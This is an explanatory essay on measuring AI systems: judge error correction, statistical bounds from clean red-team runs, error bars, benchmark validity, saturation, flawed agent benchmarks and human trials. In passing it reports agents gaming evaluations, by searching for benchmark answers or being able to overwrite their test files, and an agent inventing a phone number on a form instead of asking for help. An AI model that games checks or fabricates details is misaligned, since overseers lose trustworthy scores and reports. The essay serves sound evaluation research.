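Even a coherent comparison can lack measurement validity, sometimes because some of the test requests are harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, which is a marketing question. With no jailbreak, 31% to 52% of the requests "succeeded", depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two harmless questions.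 Answering the harmless questions still worsened a model's safety score.

### When the judge makes mistakes

The judge's errors also threaten validity. Suppose a system produces harmful output 2% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the harmful outputs but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 outputs, the judge flags 18 of the 20 harmful ones and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The measured failure rate is therefore 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the flagged outputs are harmless.

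In general, if *s* is the share of real failures that the judge catches and *f* is the share of harmless outputs that it flags:

reported rate = *s* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Such a judge can hide progress. If the developer halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate only drops from 6.7% to about 5.9%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The judge in this example overstates true rates below one third and understates those above it.

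Results for different systems may not be comparable even when the same judge scores them all, because the judge may make different mistakes on each system's outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time. The judge correctly classifies about 80% of each system's outputs, but it wrongly flags more of the first system's harmless replies and misses more of the second's failures, so it reports failure rates of 60% for the first and 46% for the second.

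Something similar may explain a reversal in published results. One jailbreak succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a judge that followed fixed rules scored it. When ChatGPT was the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%. The two sets of results support opposite conclusions about which model was safer.

Evaluators can correct for a judge's errors by solving the equation for the true rate:

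true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which is 0.02. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The evaluator has to estimate *s* and *f* by having people label some of the same outputs. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both those estimates and the main test.

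The correction divides by *s* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. When this difference is small, the division magnifies every error and makes the correction fragile. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's difference was 0.53 on one model's answers and only 0.18 on the other's. Applying a single correction to both models' biology results produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Evaluators who want to compare systems therefore need human labels for each one, which removes much of the saving from using an automatic judge.

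### No failures in *n* tests

Developers often report that a test found no harmful outputs. This result puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If a system fails with probability *p*, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. To get a 95% upper bound, an evaluator finds the value of *p* that would make a clean run 5% likely. That value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

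AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 items. If a model fails none of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is just under 0.6%, or about one in 174 requests. A service that receives a million similar requests a day could have more than 5,000 failures a day despite that result.

A clean run limits only the rate of failures that the judge would catch. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on AI agents that handle customers' transactions, describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of error patterns. If a judge catches a fifth of failures, a clean run of 520 tests is compatible with a true failure rate near 3%. If nobody has measured what share of failures the judge catches, a clean run sets no limit on the true rate.

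Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much a clean result should change anyone's mind, which an upper bound doesn't show. Kaur works in a security company's laboratory, but readers can check the formula themselves because it follows from the same basic probability.

Suppose a system has either an elevated failure rate, *p*<sub>1</sub>, or an acceptable one, *p*<sub>0</sub>. A system with the elevated rate passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>n</sup>, and a system with the acceptable rate passes with probability (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>n</sup>. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

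[(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>n</sup>

By Bayes' rule, an evaluator multiplies the earlier odds of elevated risk by this ratio to get the new odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the risk is acceptable. The evaluator can combine several tests in the same way if their results are independent.

If an elevated rate is 1% and an acceptable rate is 0.5%, the likelihood ratio of elevated to acceptable risk after 138 clean tests is 0.5, so someone who began with even odds should put the chance of elevated risk at one in three. After 520 clean tests, the ratio is about 0.07 and the chance falls to about 7%. But if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio after 520 clean tests is 0.77, and the chance falls only from 50% to about 44%.

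Kaur works out how many clean tests it takes to shift the odds by a given amount:

| Elevated and acceptable rates | To halve the odds | To cut them to a tenth | To cut them to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

Which column to use depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds that the system is safe, and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, should require the last one.

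When failures are rare, a clean result is weak evidence even if the acceptable rate is far less than half the elevated one. A system that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all 520 tests. A perfectly safe system would always pass, so even in that comparison the ratio is 0.59.

The formula supports a more moderate view of safety benchmarks than their defenders or critics usually take. A few hundred clean tests are good evidence against a harm that would show up once in a hundred requests, but no affordable number is good evidence against one that would show up once in a million. Kaur does not claim that help with weapons is that rare, since nobody has good figures on how often it occurs.

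By the same reasoning, a single failure can be evidence that a system's failure rate is acceptable. If the riskier system fails 1% of the time and the acceptable one 0.5%, an evaluator should expect about five failures in 520 tests from the first and between two and three from the second. A single failure is fewer than either, so it favours the acceptable rate by nearly seven to one. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure favours the higher rate, but only by about 1.5 to one. A reproducible failure does prove that the system can produce the harmful output, while no number of clean tests can prove that it can't.

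### Why a high success rate can be weak evidence

The formula also works for red-teaming if *p*<sub>1</sub> is the chance that a whole campaign of attacks finds a failure in an unsafe system and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the chance that it finds one in a safe system. Suppose one team breaks unsafe systems 90% of the time and safe ones 10% of the time. If it attacks a new system and finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A second team also breaks unsafe systems 90% of the time, but breaks safe ones 85% of the time. If that team finds nothing, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, and the odds fall by only a third. Even five independent campaigns in which the second team finds nothing are weaker evidence of safety than one such campaign by the first.

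Kaur made up these rates, but the principle they illustrate is sound. The strength of a test's evidence depends on how differently the test turns out for safe and unsafe systems, so a success rate against unsafe systems isn't enough without the matching rate for safe ones. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failed campaign by the first team shifts the odds about as much as 4,400 clean prompts. A small group of skilled testers can therefore provide much better evidence than a long list of prompts.

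The same principle applies to competitions. In Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, every model failed on every target behaviour, so the safer models could be identified by how many attempts it took to make them fail, but not by whether anyone eventually succeeded.

To estimate the two rates, an evaluator needs systems known to have the fault and systems known to be safe. Testing a faulty system checks that the team can find the fault. According to Kaur, developers often build such reference models, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them. The rate for safe systems is harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that a system is safe. Without at least a rough idea of both rates, a reader can't tell whether an attack failed because the system was strong or because the team was weak.

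### Tests that are not independent

All these calculations for clean results assume independent trials. An expert who sends a chatbot a hundred messages, each one shaped by the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial has to start from the beginning, preferably with a different person sending the messages. Counting each message as a trial would make a clean result look like far stronger evidence than it is.

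Prompts in a benchmark are often related too, because their writers produce many variations on a few templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of items by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average size of a group of related items and *ρ* is the correlation within groups. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4, and the set would be worth about 150 independent prompts. Kaur treats this adjustment as approximate when failures are rare, but related prompts certainly make a clean result more likely by luck.

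Anthropic's report on Claude 2 shows how the unit of counting can cause confusion. On four of 328 harmful prompts, the model gave a response that was worse than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were bad. The published figures therefore give a failure rate per prompt, although users receive single responses.

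Independent tests can also come from the wrong population. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a standard measure of similarity in wording, prompts within the benchmarks scored about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real messages. Those messages came from ordinary users, and the benchmarks may be much closer to what attackers write. But a clean benchmark result puts no upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use unless the evaluator can defend an assumption that connects benchmark prompts to ordinary messages.

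### Error bars

The standard error is the usual measure of uncertainty for a test with some failures or a benchmark with some wrong answers. If a system gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A pharmacy chatbot that answers 80% of 500 dosage questions correctly has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far each way, from 76.5% to 83.5%, so another chatbot that scored 82% would not be clearly better.

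Error bars are routine in other sciences, but many benchmark results still appear without them. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller, who works at Anthropic, collected the standard methods for use with language models, including a correction for related questions. Reading tests often have several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong. DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error barely changed.

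Evaluators can easily reduce some of the noise. When two models answer the same questions, evaluators can calculate the difference on each question instead of comparing the two averages. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation cancels out. Asking each question several times also helps, but it reduces only the variation in a model's answers, not the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

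The number of sources a test's questions come from can matter more than the number of questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 arithmetic problems and scored a small mathematics model on each. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points from one set to the next. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary formula for error bars does not account for this difference, so intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only about half the time.

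Qiu found that evaluators could correct most of this by estimating the correlation from earlier results on other questions. Data from the test itself may not be enough for this estimate. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with tasks from 12 software projects, a test of 40 tasks from one project can't show how much results vary between projects. The effect was milder there than in arithmetic, and 40 tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 tasks chosen at random.

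Whether an error bar should account for the choice of questions depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that a single percentage often blurs. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the set, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that might have been included. The pharmacy cares about generalized accuracy because its customers will ask questions that aren't among the 500 dosage questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, so two models can differ clearly on a benchmark without differing clearly on the wider set of questions.

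In NIST AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. Such a model estimates the chance that an AI system will answer a question correctly from the system's ability and the question's difficulty. They tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions about the questions. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data.

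The method can also show why a system gets things wrong. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%: reading small tables about penguins and judging whether arguments were logically valid. When asked the same question again, the models usually repeated their answer on the tables, right or wrong, but were more likely to change it on the arguments. Taking the most common of several answers might therefore help with the arguments, but it would help less with the tables, where the models would tend to repeat their mistakes.

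## What benchmarks measure

An error bar shows how much a benchmark score might change with a different set of questions. Even a small error bar doesn't show that the questions test what the benchmark is meant to measure.

### How a benchmark is built

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe how the parts of a benchmark fit together. Its builders pick a phenomenon to measure, also called the construct, and a task that stands in for it. They collect a sample of items, choose a metric for scoring the answers, and use the scores to support a claim about the phenomenon.

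GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems from 2021, is a good example. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to solve word problems with basic arithmetic. A problem might ask how many rolls each of four neighbours gets if a baker makes 24, sells two thirds and shares the rest equally among them. The builders gave their writers diverse starting prompts to get varied items, and people checked the problems before release. The metric is exact match with the correct answer, which is 2 for the baker's problem. A model gets the point even if it guessed 2, but gets nothing if it reasons well and slips at the last step.

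GSM8K's creators described it as useful for probing the "informal reasoning ability" of language models. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve school mathematics problems, but weaker evidence about reasoning in general. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a single score doesn't measure the three skills separately. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but are concerned about people treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

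The choice of items can also limit a claim. If builders take their problems from an exam that bans calculators, the numbers will make the arithmetic easy, so a good score won't predict how a model does with larger numbers.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how well other researchers handle these steps. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

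One reviewer answered a list of questions about each paper, and a second reviewer did the same for 46 of them. Their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate, so small differences between the figures mean little.

| Step | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Phenomenon | 78.2% of papers define what they measure, and 47.8% of those definitions are contested |
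| Task | Under 10% use complete real-world tasks |
| Items | 12.3% use only data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% use some |
| Metric | 81.3% use exact matching at least in part, and 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Claim | 53.4% offer evidence that the benchmark is valid |

Some of these figures are not as bad as they look. "Harmlessness" has no agreed definition, so a benchmark developer who writes down a contested one still helps readers. An artificial task can help isolate a single ability. The 16.0% figure is harder to excuse, because the statistical methods are easy to apply.

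The review leaves out everything published after 2024 and benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it describes academic practice through 2024 better than it describes the tests developers now feature when they launch a model.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | It has a definition, but no separate measure of reading and reasoning |
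| Measure only the phenomenon | Arithmetic slips lower the score; the builders gave their own model a calculator but did not make one part of the benchmark |
| Use representative items | The problems are varied, but there are no reworded versions to test whether phrasing matters |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The problems are new |
| Prepare for contamination | There is no secret reserve of problems, and no marker text to help detect copies in training data |
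| Use statistics to compare models | The builders report several runs with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | The builders did not do this |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | The builders compare it with other sets of problems, but do not explain how school mathematics relates to reasoning in general |

The missing calculator matters because one evaluator may supply it and another may not, which makes their scores hard to compare.

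### Looking for the ability behind the scores

One of the review's authors has tried to assess validity with statistics instead of by reading papers. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and scores on either should match scores on a spelling test less closely. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis (Kearns, 2025), looked for such patterns in the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The tasks include counting objects, detecting sarcasm and reading small tables about penguins.

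Psychologists use factor analysis for this purpose. They treat each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, plus an error specific to the test:

score = (weight × ability, added up over all the abilities) + error

When Kearns applied the standard version to the 19 tasks, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Earlier researchers had found a similar factor and called it general ability. Kearns argues that it is mostly a stand-in for model size, because larger models do better at nearly everything.

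Kearns's own version lets a model's size influence its abilities directly. It also assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability grows, rather than a straight line. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, and they were easier to interpret. One, for example, mainly affected tasks that involve keeping track of several steps. A version that kept the curve but left out the size effect gave almost the same split, so the curve probably explains most of the change.

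Kearns then left out each task in turn and used the estimated abilities to predict the highest scores on it. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a leading alternative. A single task accounts for roughly 70% of that gap, and a gap at least as large would appear about 64% of the time even if the two methods were equally good. The thesis offers a reasonable way to quantify construct validity, but it doesn't yet show that the estimated abilities are real. All the tasks were multiple-choice, and none concerned safety.

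The influence of general ability is a problem for safety benchmarks too. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that, across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with both general capability and the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

A pharmacy chatbot that knows more about medicines will recommend fewer dangerous doses, which benefits its customers whatever the cause. But the developer might have got the same improvement without any work on safety, so a better safety score is poor evidence that such work succeeded.

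### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They took the gap between the best model's score and the fifth-best model's, and divided it by the standard error of that gap to get *R*. Their index is

saturation = e<sup>−*R*²</sup>

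which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which they call high saturation, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

These counts depend on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treated a benchmark with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the best model answers 92% of 400 questions correctly and the fifth-best answers 90%. If the 400 questions count as 20, the index is 0.95, but if they all count, it is 0.38. When Akhtar and colleagues tested the effect of this choice, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. Counting every question can only lower the index, so 29 is at the high end.

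The index also can't distinguish a benchmark that models have solved from one where the best models are all stuck at the same low score.

Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation in larger benchmarks, but this is partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, too few to be conclusive. Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old, a difference that was not statistically significant.

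Saturation is good news if the benchmark is valid, because it means models have mastered the task. It is still inconvenient for anyone choosing between two models with nearly the same score.

A difficult benchmark can quickly become obsolete. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when they were chosen. The leaderboard that supplied Kearns's data included it among six benchmarks, and closed in March 2025 because its organisers considered the set obsolete.

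Many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 are largely solved as of late 2026. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) lists several prominent benchmarks, including SWE-bench for repairing software and ARC-AGI for abstract puzzles, for which researchers have released successors since 2024. It adds that the successors are already approaching their own limits. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations".

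### Contamination and faulty items

Some high scores come from contamination, where the model's training data included test items or near copies of them. When researchers wrote new problems similar to those in GSM8K, models did significantly worse on them. Bean and colleagues conclude that contamination had probably raised the scores on the original problems.

A model that can search the web may find a benchmark's answers even if it never saw them in training. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task. The researchers discovered this only by inspecting the agents' logs.

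Scores can also be inflated without a leak. Developers keep the techniques that raise their results on a popular benchmark, so over the years their models become adapted to that benchmark in particular.

Faulty items are also common. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as contamination or wrong answers, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared results on all 50 tasks with those on the 26 sound ones. Accuracy was significantly higher on the sound tasks, and the agents also seemed better at judging their own chances of success. The faulty answer key had made agents look overconfident by marking correct answers wrong.

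### Benchmarks for agents

τ-bench is one of many benchmarks that test agents. The builders of such a benchmark supply tools and an environment, such as a mock booking system, and a program usually checks the result when the agent has finished. This allows more realistic tasks than a list of questions, but it also creates more ways for the score to be wrong.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound score. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grading program reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The paper turns these conditions into a checklist, adds items on reporting, and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all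 ten had gaps in their reporting.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much some of the faults mattered:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | In some tasks the right response is to change nothing, so an agent that does nothing passes | A do-nothing agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
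| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | Scores for correct code are about 31 points too high |
| OSWorld (tasks in a web browser) | 13 of 46 tasks broke when real websites changed | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

An agent that did nothing beat an agent built on GPT-4o, then a well-known OpenAI model. When a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, the agent should refuse, and the booking system looks the same whether the agent refused politely or never replied.

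Builders can fix such faults once they know about them. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites. One kind of attack makes a database pause and uses the length of the delay to infer what the database contains. The scoring program only checked whether the pause command appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by inserting the command anywhere. Zhu and colleagues found that this had raised measured performance by 32.5 points, and they corrected the flaw.

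Other researchers have started to use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), an evaluation of agents that try to improve scientific machine-learning methods, assesses itself against the checklist's three parts. The researchers kept the agents away from the final test data and had one separate agent compute the scores and another check for cheating. They say the main gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers. Although this is a self-assessment, it gives readers specific claims to check.

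A valid score can still hide how an agent behaves from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics to study what they call reliability, by which they mean a property of the agent and not of the measurement. The metrics cover four areas:

- consistency, or whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task
- robustness, or whether it copes with rewordings and technical faults
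- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results
- safety, or how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does

One measure of consistency of outcome is the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. Suppose one agent always completes the same half of the tasks and never completes the others, while a second agent has an even chance of completing each task. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0. An employer could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but would have to check everything the second one did.

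Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models' confidence matched their results more closely, and they broke fewer rules.

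Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would have an excellent average. Their results come from two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and developers have since released newer models. Still, they show that a rising accuracy score is not enough evidence to justify letting an agent work unsupervised.

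### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what agents can do. When a task is precise enough to score automatically, developers can also train models for it, which inflates scores. An agent may also fail because of a CAPTCHA when it could have done the rest of the task. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend adding "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks, help it past irrelevant obstacles, and study its logs in detail.

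In the first experiment, researchers asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because of the agent's mistake, when it lost track of its login details. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied.

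The logs showed that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for help, which a pass mark would have hidden. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing, so Apple's approval was not strong evidence of quality.

This kind of test lacks much of what makes a benchmark useful. One success shows that an agent can do something, but not how often it would succeed. Nobody can rank models from single runs, because the same agent may vary more between runs than two agents differ from each other. The internet also changes, so repeating the test a year later would not be a fair comparison. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limitations because they want early warning of new abilities, and for that purpose a single success is useful. App store operators, for example, can prepare for a large number of automated submissions.

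A failure is harder to interpret. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training or found them online. For each question, the agents had six days and $3,000 worth of access to AI models. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

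The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, stuck with approaches that weren't working, and spent less than half of their $3,000 budget. The human authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A second attempt at one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems.

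Agents have beaten human experts on narrower research tasks that a program can score, such as making a small language model train faster. Those results don't conflict with the rejections, because an agent that improves a given score doesn't have to decide which question is worth asking or when the evidence is good enough. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers had already answered the question in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the work. Developers have also released stronger models since the experiment in August 2026, so it is better evidence about what narrow benchmarks leave out than about what the newest agents can do.

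### A safety benchmark with grades

Safety benchmarks usually consist of prompts that a system should handle carefully. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents version 1.0 of a benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics. The benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime and self-harm to defamation and unqualified medical advice.

The benchmark has 24,000 prompts. Developers can practise on half, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret for official grading so that developers can't train for the test. Each half has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Some imitate users who ask directly for something harmful, and others imitate users who use a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The system gets one message at a time, and a group of AI judges decides whether each reply breaks the benchmark's rules.

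The grade depends on the share of replies that break the rules. Only the top grade has a fixed threshold. The other thresholds are set relative to a reference, which is the second-lowest share among openly available models with fewer than 15 billion weights. The last column of the table assumes that this reference is 2%.

| Grade | Rule | Share of violating replies if the reference has 2% |
|---|---|---|
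| Excellent | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's share | At most 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's share | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times | 6% or more |

A "Good" grade means that a system is about as safe as a good small model, which may not be safe enough for a particular use. As small models improve, the same performance will earn a lower grade.

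Ghosh and colleagues consider the judges' errors the largest source of uncertainty. They designed the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so the judges also flag many harmless replies. These false flags matter less for the lower grades, because the same judges score the reference system. But if the judges wrongly flag more than 0.1% of harmless replies, even a system that never broke a rule would not be graded Excellent.

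The rules also leave out some important harms. For medical, legal, financial and election questions, the judges check whether a reply gives advice without a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is correct. The pharmacy chatbot could get a dose badly wrong, tell the customer to consult a doctor, and pass. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that an expert attacker would get harmful replies much more often than the benchmark's prompts do.

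### Why benchmarks remain useful

None of these researchers wants to abolish benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 for one result about one agent, whereas a benchmark can be used to test every model on hundreds of tasks, with automatic scoring and results that others can repeat. The statistician David Donoho credits such shared tests with much of the progress in machine learning over the past 50 years.

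Repeatability also makes mistakes easier to find. Zhu and colleagues could run an agent that does nothing on τ-bench because the tasks and the scoring program were public, and they could measure how far scores on CVE-Bench fell after a correction. Nobody can rerun Apple's review of the breathing app in the same way.

Benchmarks work best for failures that happen often. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot recommends too high a dose in one of every 50 conversations about painkillers. Testing it on 300 realistic and independent questions would almost certainly reveal the problem and give a rough idea of how common it is. The company could then cheaply run the same questions after every update to see whether its fix had worked. Only an experiment with people could show whether customers notice the wrong dose or take it, but that would cost far more.

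## Experiments with people

To find out what customers do with the pharmacy chatbot's advice, the company could recruit 400 people, describe the same bad headache to all of them, and ask which medicine they would take. Half of them, chosen at random, would use the chatbot. The other half, the control group, would use whatever they normally use, such as a search engine or the leaflet in the box.

People who choose to use a chatbot differ from people who don't. They may be younger, for example, or better at looking things up. Random assignment spreads such differences, including ones nobody thought to measure, roughly evenly across both groups, so a large gap in the results probably comes from the chatbot.

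The company should also decide in advance which outcome counts, such as the share of people who choose a safe medicine, and register that choice publicly. If it measured ten unrelated outcomes and the chatbot had no effect on any of them, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one looked statistically significant.

Suppose 60% of the chatbot group and 50% of the control group choose a safe medicine. The effect size is 10 percentage points, or 1.2 expressed as a risk ratio. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from just above 0 to just under 20 percentage points. The chatbot probably helps, but the company still wouldn't know whether it helps much.

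Testing the model alone could not produce this estimate. A benchmark has no control group, so it cannot show how people would have managed without the system. It also doesn't involve users, who decide what to ask, what to leave out and whether to believe the answer.

### Medical decisions by members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a trial of this kind, run at the University of Oxford. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten written scenarios about everyday health problems. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

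The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used any source they liked. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later replaced the participants with a model that played the patient.

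| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a model did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they did worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, with an interval from 1.45 to 2.13.

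The transcripts help explain the gap. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the information needed. Participants then had trouble identifying the good suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, and participants' final lists were only slightly better, at 39%. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

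Tests without real users did not predict these failures. The models usually reached the pass mark on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. The simulated patients varied much less than real people, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to the human participants' success. The problem extends beyond medicine. *ChatBench* (2025) compares models alone with people using them on the same questions, and reports that the two methods lead to significantly different conclusions in several subjects.

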